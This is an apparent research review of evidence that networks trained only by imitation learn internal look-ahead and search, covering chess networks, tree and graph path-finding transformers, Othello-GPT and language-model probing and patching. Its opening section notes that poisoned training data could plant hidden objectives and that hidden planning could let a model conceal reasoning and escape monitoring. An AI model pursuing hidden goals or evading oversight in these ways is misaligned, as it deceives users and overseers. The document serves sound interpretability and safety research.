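# Evidence that networks trained purely by imitation learn internal planning and search

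## Imitation training, planning, and how planning inside a network is tested

In imitation training, a neural network learns to reproduce examples, such as the moves in recorded chess games, a chess engine's evaluations, or the next word in a human text. The network gets no reward based on the results of its own outputs. Large language models start with long training of this kind on human writing, and some strong chess networks are trained only by imitation. Researchers have looked inside such networks to find out whether imitation alone can teach them to plan, meaning to represent a future move or word and use it to choose the current one.

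Whether networks trained by imitation learn to plan matters for AI safety. Anyone who can add examples to a training set can try to give a model an objective hidden from its users, such as steering customers towards one company's products. A model that has only learned a stock of responses will repeat the examples' behaviour in similar situations, but one that can represent an outcome and choose steps towards it might pursue the objective in ways that no example contained. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) add in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that planning which never appears in a model's written output could escape monitoring.

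### Copying examples and learning from outcomes

Imitation training also goes by the name of supervised training or, where the examples are actions, behaviour cloning. Each example pairs an input x with an output y to copy. The network assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output, and training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

The sum runs over all the examples, and the loss reaches zero only if the network gives every copied output a probability of 1. In the behaviour-cloning experiments in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), x is a chess position and y is the move to copy. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

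In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a reward function R scores the result, and training raises the expected reward E[R], averaged over the model's own outputs. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares this objective with the imitation objective for language models. Suppose a chess position has a single winning move, and a network gives that move a probability of 0.2. If the training example contains the winning move, the imitation loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.22. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses a move itself, the game continues to its end, and a win brings a reward of 1. If the player in the example blundered, imitation training raises the probability of the blunder, because the loss measures only agreement with the example, while reinforcement learning lowers it after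 enough lost games.

Neither objective measures how the network arrives at its move, so planning can develop under either if it improves the score and the network is large enough to carry it out. The pressure to plan may differ, though. A language model in pretraining always receives the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself, so it is penalized little for preparing badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models that have to continue from their own earlier choices, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, may face more pressure to plan.

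"Purely by imitation" is also a matter of degree, because something had to produce the examples. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and labelled them with the moves that the chess engine Stockfish 16 preferred after calculating for 50 milliseconds per legal move. Their network ran no search program when it played, but it learned to copy the choices of one. Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, is further from pure imitation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of its policy network, the part that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move. That version learned by supervised training on the search results of an earlier Leela model. Ruoss and colleagues list a Leela network of the same T82 series under reinforcement learning, but note that its training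 protocol was unpublished when they wrote.

Human games and texts also come from planners, though less systematic ones. A network trained to imitate a planner does not necessarily plan, since a large enough collection of simple rules might reproduce many of the same choices. But the source of the training data does limit what a positive finding would show. A network that learns look-ahead from an engine's moves has had millions of consistent, carefully calculated decisions to fit, and networks may not learn look-ahead as readily from ordinary text. Many language models are also harder to use as evidence because their makers follow pretraining with instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The cleanest test among language models is a base model, which has had only next-token pretraining.

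### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, while Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares of the board as one token. At every token position the network keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. In simplified form, the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of one layer is:

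new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much information to take from every other position, then copies it in those proportions. In a language model, a head can take information only from earlier tokens, but in Leela's network it can take information from any square. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

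Activations are the numbers computed at each stage of this process. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, and it is often a direction in the space of possible vectors. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the vector at each position is the sum of the input there and everything earlier layers have added. If a language model represents a word that it will write six tokens from now, that representation must be in one of these sums at a position before the word. Researchers can try to read it there, or overwrite it and see what the model writes instead.

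### Four ways to find the same move

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a chess puzzle in which White has one winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A network that has learned from examples might play the knight move for several reasons.

The network might apply a heuristic, a rule that picks an output from features of the current situation without representing what comes later. Some arrangement of knight, rook and enemy king may have accompanied a knight sacrifice in thousands of training positions, so the network raises the probability of the sacrifice whenever that arrangement appears. The rule works because the sacrifice leads to checkmate, but the network's activations need not represent the checkmate at all. A memorised answer to a familiar position also counts as a heuristic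 here.

People easily mistake a stored model of the present state for planning. Some networks receive a game only as a list of moves, without the board. To continue the game well, such a network may compute where every piece now stands, then choose a knight move by applying a heuristic to the reconstructed board. Both steps use only the current position. As Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, representing the current board is different from representing the positions that could follow from it.

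Look-ahead means representing a future move or state and using it to choose the present move. Here the network would represent the rook on h4 and the mate it gives, and would choose the knight move because it leads there. Jenner and colleagues report evidence of look-ahead in Leela's policy network. Search is look-ahead that compares several continuations before choosing. A searching network would also represent, for example, what follows if the rook moves at once, and would reject that line as worse. A network can look ahead without searching if its heuristics have already picked out a single line to follow.

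All four routes end with the knight on g6, so an observer who sees only the move cannot tell which one the network took. Sion calls this behavioural underdetermination. The routes can also overlap. Sion cites research on successor representations, which are stored predictions of which states tend to follow which. These can support flexible choices without simulating the future at the moment of choosing. Even a choice that adapts sensibly to a new situation therefore does not prove look-ahead, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

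### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. To look for the rook move in the puzzle, they would gather activations from many positions, label each position with White's move after Black's reply, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training data, the activations hold information about the later move.

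Some of that success may come from the probe itself. A large enough classifier can compute an answer that the network never computed, or pick up a feature that is only correlated with the right answer. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and, as a control, testing how well the probe learns randomly assigned labels.

Even a well-controlled probing result shows only that the information is present in the network, whose later layers may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on artificial datasets in which probes recovered a property well above chance, even though it was distributed as random noise and so could not have helped with the network's task.

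A further difficulty in testing for planning is that a probe can predict a later output that the model hasn't planned. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, a probe could correctly predict that it will write 10 three steps later, because the current number determines the later one. But the model only adds two to the last number, and it can write 6 without any representation of 10. The same holds for a model that always outputs the same token.

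Much of what happens later in a game or text follows from its present state, so a probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well the input and the current choice alone predict the future. Sion made that comparison in small worlds described in text. A language model chose one path, and the probe had to identify the continuation of a path the model had not chosen. The probe scored 0.020 on matched pairs, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up analysis showed that a probe that can tell which candidate the model chose can sometimes find the unchosen one by elimination. When Sion designed matched worlds to prevent this, accuracy was 0.521, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model had no representation of the other path, since a different probe might find one.

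### Changing activations: ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information and watch the output. The bluntest method is ablation, in which the experimenter sets some activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If ablating the vector at h4 made the network abandon the knight move, something in that vector must have mattered, but the experiment would not show what, because the vector also holds whatever else the network stores about the square. The later layers may also fail simply because an all-zero vector is unlike anything they received in training.

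Activation patching replaces the activations with those from a second, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with the saved values. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The test does not show how the model represents English or factual statements, because both prompts are factual statements in English. For the chess puzzle, the second input would be the same board with one small change that spoils the mate.

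Copying activations from the spoiled position into the run on the original one tests whether the overwritten part is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both component A and component B, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but repairing only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, breaking one may have no effect, because the other still produces the output. Real language models contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component can be important even if breaking it has little effect.

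A successful patch shows that intervening on part of a network can change the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling that part *the* mechanism, since intervening on other parts may work equally well. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards identifying the mechanism. The result also covers only the kinds of input used in the experiment.

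In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations, or turns a feature up or down, to push the model towards a given output. If strengthening a feature for "night" makes a model write "night", the feature can influence the output, but the model might never activate it at that point without steering. Barez and colleagues add that a push may affect several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with the normal computation. Pushing too hard breaks the model. Nainani and colleagues put cases where steering produces nonsense into a separate "can't say" category, because general damage to the model would make a planned word disappear, just as damage to a plan would.

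Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning with a probe and a patch, and the two methods gave different results. They gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on Llama-3 8B used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then overwrote that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually remained. They acknowledge that several features might jointly determine the animal, in which case an experimenter would have to change all of them.

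Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same split in models completing rhymes. In most of the larger models they tested, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect. They call the decodable information a "planning-compatible representation" and reserve "causally active planning site" for a place where a patch redirects the output. This distinction matters because much of the older evidence for planning in language models comes from probes alone.

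### Forward and backward planning

An internal representation can causally influence a network's output without being a plan. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. Forward planning requires the model to represent a word or concept more than one token before producing it, and that representation must cause the model to produce it. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word or concept.

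Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written. If a feature for "accountant" is already active and makes "an" more likely, and the model then writes "accountant", the model meets both conditions. An experimenter can check this by suppressing the feature and measuring whether "an" becomes less likely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar over a longer stretch when it represents "rabbit" before writing the line of verse that ends in that word.

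"The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only one of the conditions. A model may form a representation of Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model has probably done nothing to prepare for the name. The animal stories look similar. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would also fit many other animals.

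Nainani and colleagues use a related test. They look for a feature that points to a future word, suppress it at an earlier position, and let the model continue writing. They count the feature as planning if the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the future word disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the word, they call the process improvisation. A program can do most of the checking, so the test suits large numbers of cases. But it only requires the words in between to change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the planned word, which is more convincing evidence of a plan but much harder to measure.

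In chess, the counterpart of backward planning is look-ahead. For example, a representation of the rook on h4 helps cause the knight's move to g6. Forward planning has no direct counterpart in a policy network like Leela's, which receives each position as a new input and carries nothing over from the previous move.

None of these tests establishes search. To do that, researchers would need to find representations of at least two continuations and show that changing how good one appears changes which one the model chooses. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides part of this evidence. In its shorter test problems, the hidden states of a model trained on next-token prediction shared 7.6 times as much information with a correct branch that the model did not take as with an unrelated decoy. In the longer problems, the ratio was 1.45. The model kept some record of the alternative,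 but the measurement does not show whether it compared the two branches.

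## Small transformers trained to find paths in trees and graphs

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to write out the path from the root of a tree to a given goal, then worked out most of the algorithm it had learned. Researchers know more about this network than about any other that learned to look ahead by imitation.

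A tree here is a set of numbered nodes connected by edges that run from parent to child. Every node has exactly one parent except the root, which has none. Brinkmann and colleagues generated random trees of 16 nodes in which no node had more than two children. Each prompt listed a tree's edges, then gave one of the leaves (nodes without children) as the goal, and ended with the root. The network learned by next-token prediction to continue with the nodes on the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with their edges in shuffled order, it gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Memorisation can't explain that score, since there are about 2 × 10^20 possible trees by Brinkmann and colleagues' formula.

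The first step is hard because, if the root has two children, nothing about either child shows which one leads to the goal. Working back from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that finding the path from root to goal requires finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it. The network has to do this in a single forward pass, before it writes anything. The training examples contain only finished paths, which don't demonstrate the method, since a tree has just one path between two nodes and any correct method would produce it.

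### Backward chaining on a small tree

In a tree with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, C→F and F→G, the correct first step from the root A to the goal G is C. Both B and C have children, so looking one step down from A isn't enough to choose between them.

The prompt gives each edge as two tokens, the parent followed by the child. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent into the position of its child, so the vector at G in the pair "F G" holds the whole edge. The same head copies the goal, G, into the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In layer 2, the head at the final position attends to the edge that ends in G and copies its parent, F. Layer 3 copies F's parent, C, in the same way, and layer 4 copies C's parent, A, which is the path's current node. The final position now holds the chain G, F, C, A, and the network outputs C, the next node on the path. Brinkmann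 and colleagues call this backward chaining.

Layer 1 only prepares the edges, so six layers can climb at most five of them. For more distant goals, the network runs the same climb at several positions in parallel. Suppose the tree continues below G through H, I and J to a new goal, K, seven edges from A. After four layers, the final position holds K, J, I and H, and the position of a comma in the edge list may hold H, G, F and C from a climb that started at H. The last two layers can copy that second path into the final position, joining the two at H.

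Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "register tokens" for positions, such as the comma's, that hold nothing the task still needs and so are free to serve as working memory. These positions come before the goal in the prompt, and this transformer can't pass information from later tokens to earlier ones, so they start climbing the tree without information about the goal. Each tends to start from the same node number in every tree (position 36 usually starts from node 6), and the result is useful only if that node lies on the right path.

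The network has a fallback for the remaining cases. In the last two layers, every edge except those leaving the current node raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes. But a leaf's score can only fall, and the score of a child of the current node can only rise if that child has children of its own. The network therefore favours a next step that isn't a dead end. Brinkmann and colleagues call this "one-step lookahead", but in this report's terms it is a heuristic, because it ignores where the goal is. It works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

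### Testing the account

Probes gave the first support for this account. A linear probe at the child's position identified the edge with an F1 score of 1.00 after layer 1, up from 0.11 before it. To test whether the network used such information, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that swaps activations between inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the same intermediate result. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should not hurt the network's performance. For example, on the backward-chaining account, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node there, even if the rest of the trees differ.

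With these swaps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still matched most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers, which merge paths and apply the heuristic, made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. When Brinkmann and colleagues left the contributions of the register tokens and edges to those two layers unchanged, the network kept most of its performance at every path length.

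A separate experiment replaced the activations at the register tokens with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect at greater distances, where the network should start to depend on the register tokens.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but not of search. Climbing the tree from the goal never requires choosing between branches, and the register tokens supply pieces of a path rather than alternative paths. The analysis also covers a narrow range of inputs, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edges but analysed only prompts that listed edges from the leaves up to the root. They also gave each node one token as a parent and another as a child, which may have made edges easier to match.

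### Graphs, where the way back can fork

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used directed acyclic graphs, which have one-way edges and no loops. Several edges can lead into the same vertex, so the route back from the goal can branch, unlike in a tree. The network received the edges, a start and a goal, and had to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

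Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by how far the network must look before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones:

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

P is the path to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the other paths from the start that don't overlap with P. If the goal is five steps away but the only wrong turn reaches a dead end after two, L is 2, because the network can rule out the wrong turn and take the other path.

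Random graphs were poor training data. Nearly all of them had an L of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 vertices a value above 6 was extremely unlikely. A network trained on them did badly even at L = 5, which appeared in its training data. Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" examples, with a chain of L edges from start to goal and wrong branches at least as long. With only these chains, the start would have been the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex would have had exactly one, a pattern the network could have used to identify the start. To prevent this, they added a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with random connections, and they shuffled the labels. A six-layer network trained on balanced examples with L up to 20 was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested. When they capped L at 12 in training, the network could handle 13 and 14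 but nothing higher.

To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed the attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then changed vertex labels and positions in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. From this they built a diagram of the computation for each of 2,000 inputs. In networks that had learned the task, almost all the diagrams matched an algorithm they call path merging. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges such sets. If vertex 3 is in the set for vertex 1, and vertex 5 is in the set for vertex 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. They did not find this pattern in an untrained network.

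Path merging is closer to search than backward chaining, since in principle it also builds sets for the vertices on wrong branches. But the check followed only the vertices on the path to the goal, and it discarded any attention operation that didn't fit the hypothesis. It shows that the network contains a path-merging route to the answer, but not that the network compares the branches with each other. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

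Saparov and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Using larger networks didn't help. They reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no visible effect on how much training they needed to get past it. When networks could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another, they learned the task with only three layers but still struggled with larger graphs.

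### Copying a search procedure

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) hid the map from the network, which could see all of it in the puzzles described so far. At each step the network picked an unvisited node in a tree or maze, and the environment returned that node's children and a noisy estimate of the average reward below it. The networks learned by behaviour cloning from the recorded steps of search algorithms. Some used simple rules, such as picking a node whose parent had the highest estimate. Others worked down from the root at every step, and the most sophisticated of these balanced searching promising branches against searching little-explored ones.

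On new trees and mazes, the networks scored about as well as the algorithms they copied. Kim and colleagues then compared the probabilities that each network and the algorithm it copied gave to the possible next nodes. The probabilities were close for the simple rules and much further apart for the algorithms that walk down from the root. One reason they give is that the training records showed which node the algorithm picked but not the walk that led to it. The networks also handled conditions somewhat harder than those in training, but their performance fell as the conditions became less like training, and deeper trees were the hardest for them.

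The same kind of training improved an existing language model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on search records for the task of getting from one academic paper to another through the work of co-authors. Its success rate rose from 26% to 50%. When an external search algorithm chose the fine-tuned model's steps, the rate was 55%.

These experiments show that a network trained to imitate examples can learn a search procedure that works in unfamiliar spaces. They are weaker evidence of planning inside the network, because the prompt contained a record of the search, the environment supplied the estimates, and picking the item with the best estimate from a list does not require representing a future state.

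### How far one forward pass can reach

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how far it can look ahead in one pass. In backward chaining, each layer moves back one edge, so the reach grows linearly with the number of layers. Merging reaches further because each layer can join two stretches of path that earlier layers have computed, so the reach can double from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. That is how six layers could handle L = 20 in the graph experiments, while six layers of backward chaining cover only five edges.

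Several theoretical results make this more precise. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that a transformer can determine whether a graph is connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that d layers are enough for any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices, which gives 1,024 vertices for 40 layers. They also point out that, under common conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can solve the problem for graphs of every size. For path-finding, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can check whether each possible next step leads to the goal within a horizon of

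1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Six layers give 9 steps and eight give 33. These are guarantees rather than ceilings, and they concern what some setting of the weights could do, which training may never find.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested transformers on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model is given the end of one branch and has to output the first node on it without writing any intermediate steps. Earlier work had reported that next-token training fails completely on such graphs. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length, so that it could not work up from easier cases. An eight-layer transformer learned to handle branches three nodes long but not four, and extra layers made no difference. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled branches of up to five nodes. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues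 could only prompt with examples, handled up to seven with its written reasoning switched off. They did not test the stronger models released since.

The models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. Models trained on branches of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter branches did better than chance on those lengths. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks got so much further, because balanced training data mixed short problems with long ones and a network could learn the basic operation on the short ones and then repeat it.

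Depth also influences whether a network learns an algorithm or a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a random graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed nearly every time on graphs made of two separate chains. For a simplified transformer with L layers, Ye and colleagues proved that the correct algorithm works up to a distance of exactly 3^L, or nine steps for two layers. When connected nodes are further apart than that, the algorithm can't link them, and training favours a cruder rule that treats nodes with many edges as probably connected. When they removed graphs that exceeded this limit from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers generalised to the chains.

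Writing out intermediate steps gets around the depth limit, because each new token adds a forward pass that can build on the last. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out a complete depth-first search this way. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backward from the goal, and the models solved star graphs of length twenty after only 20 training updates.

### From puzzles to natural data

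The designers built these puzzles to require look-ahead. The prompt contains the entire map and names the goal, every training answer is correct, and the balanced and star graphs were designed without shortcuts. A network that learns from recorded games or ordinary text has to work out what can follow from what, and often what the goal is. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

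Natural data probably resembles the random graphs more than the balanced ones. A player or writer can often choose the next move or word well without looking far ahead, and rules of thumb earn partial credit. But natural data also mixes easy problems with hard ones, the condition that let small networks build up to deep look-ahead.

Xu and colleagues tested models that had no special training on their puzzle. Given only instructions, these models beat chance on branches of length three (Qwen3-8B) to five (GPT-5.4), so general training seems to produce a little look-ahead of this kind. But these are not base models, so imitation alone may not explain the result.

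The tree network used a heuristic for cases its algorithm couldn't handle, even though its training data required exact answers. Heuristics work much better in chess and ordinary prose, so look-ahead is probably one contribution among many there and harder to isolate.

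## Board states inside models trained on game transcripts

A path-finding network receives the whole map, but a network trained on game transcripts would have to work out the current position from a list of moves before it could plan. The best-known test of whether networks do this comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello.

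### A network that never received a board

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its later colour.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The tokens start out as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained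 network. Memorisation can't explain the synthetic version's low error rate, because it rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer of the network trained on synthetic games, against 26.2% for a random network, so the probes' own capacity doesn't explain their accuracy.

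To check that Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. They adjusted the activations x at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe p read off a board B′ on which E6 was black and nothing else had changed:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L is the probe's cross-entropy loss for the new board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth upward, because later layers could otherwise reconstruct the old board from information the edit missed.

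Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it cut them from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have contained those positions.

### Mine, yours and empty

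Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear only because Li and colleagues had labelled each square as black, white or empty. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, compared with about 75% using the original labels.

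The same kind of probe scored about 35% on a random network. A tougher baseline, which ignores the network and predicts the most common state of each square at that point in the game, scored 61.8%. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports a result similar to Nanda and colleagues', with 99.4% accuracy at layer 5 on 1,000 new games.

A linear code makes editing simple. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired state to the residual stream:

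x′ = x + α p_d

where d is mine, yours or empty. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network keeps track of what the last move changed as well as the resulting board.

Some other networks trained on Othello encode the board but don't seem to use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions, including one with a single layer that still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from that network, but editing this encoded board did not steer its predictions. Edits worked in a four-layer network. In the eight-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers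 and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was still close to its highest accuracy.

Even the full-sized network doesn't always need the complete board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board in this part of the game still changed the predictions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for finding legal moves, much as the tree network in the previous section combined an algorithm with a heuristic.

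### Chess, and the strength of the players

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same methods had worked poorly on Othello games between humans and suspects that the dataset was too small. Karvonen therefore trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation.

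The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the Stockfish engine, rated roughly 1300 Elo, about the level of a casual club player. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games still matched a game in the training data.

Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. To test the effect of editing the board state, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the move list in the input unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were moves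 of the missing piece. The edit also made some other pieces less distinct, which may explain some of the moves that were still illegal.

Estimating how good the players are can also help a network predict moves in human games, since strong and weak players choose different moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. Karvonen then averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players' to get a "skill vector".

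In normal games, adding this vector raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves resemble weak play, so the network continues the game as weak players would, and that adding the vector counteracts this.

The skill vector shows that a network trained by imitation can be more capable than its play suggests, because it is predicting the moves of a particular kind of player. The extra strength might come from deeper look-ahead inside the network or just from better heuristics, and a win rate can't show which.

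### Many local rules

A model can compute an accurate board without a general procedure. Othello-GPT seems to contain many separate rules about particular squares, whereas a programmer would probably write one routine that checks the eight directions from any square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4.

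Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used at most four successive tests of the board and the last move to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when these neurons' activations were replaced with the trees' predictions, but dropped sharply when they were replaced with their averages.

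In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues looked at moves that can be legal for different reasons. H3, for example, might be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal and 0.8% of positions where another pattern did. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but the network usually has another way to find the move. Singh and colleagues also cite research on circuits that track flipped discs across the whole game and don't fit short rules.

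These findings are compatible with the idea that the network has a model of the board, although they are sometimes set against it. The trees take facts about the board as inputs, and Singh and colleagues describe a network that first computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. The network's representation of the board may also be more unified than the rules that operate on it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats square and colour as distinct concepts and looks for structure shared by the separate probe directions.

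In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and searched for linear maps that would align one model's activations with another's. Across the pairs they report, similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%. They take this as strong evidence that different models learn the same representation of the board. However, they compared final layers, which feed directly into the prediction, so some of the similarity may just reflect agreement about the next move.

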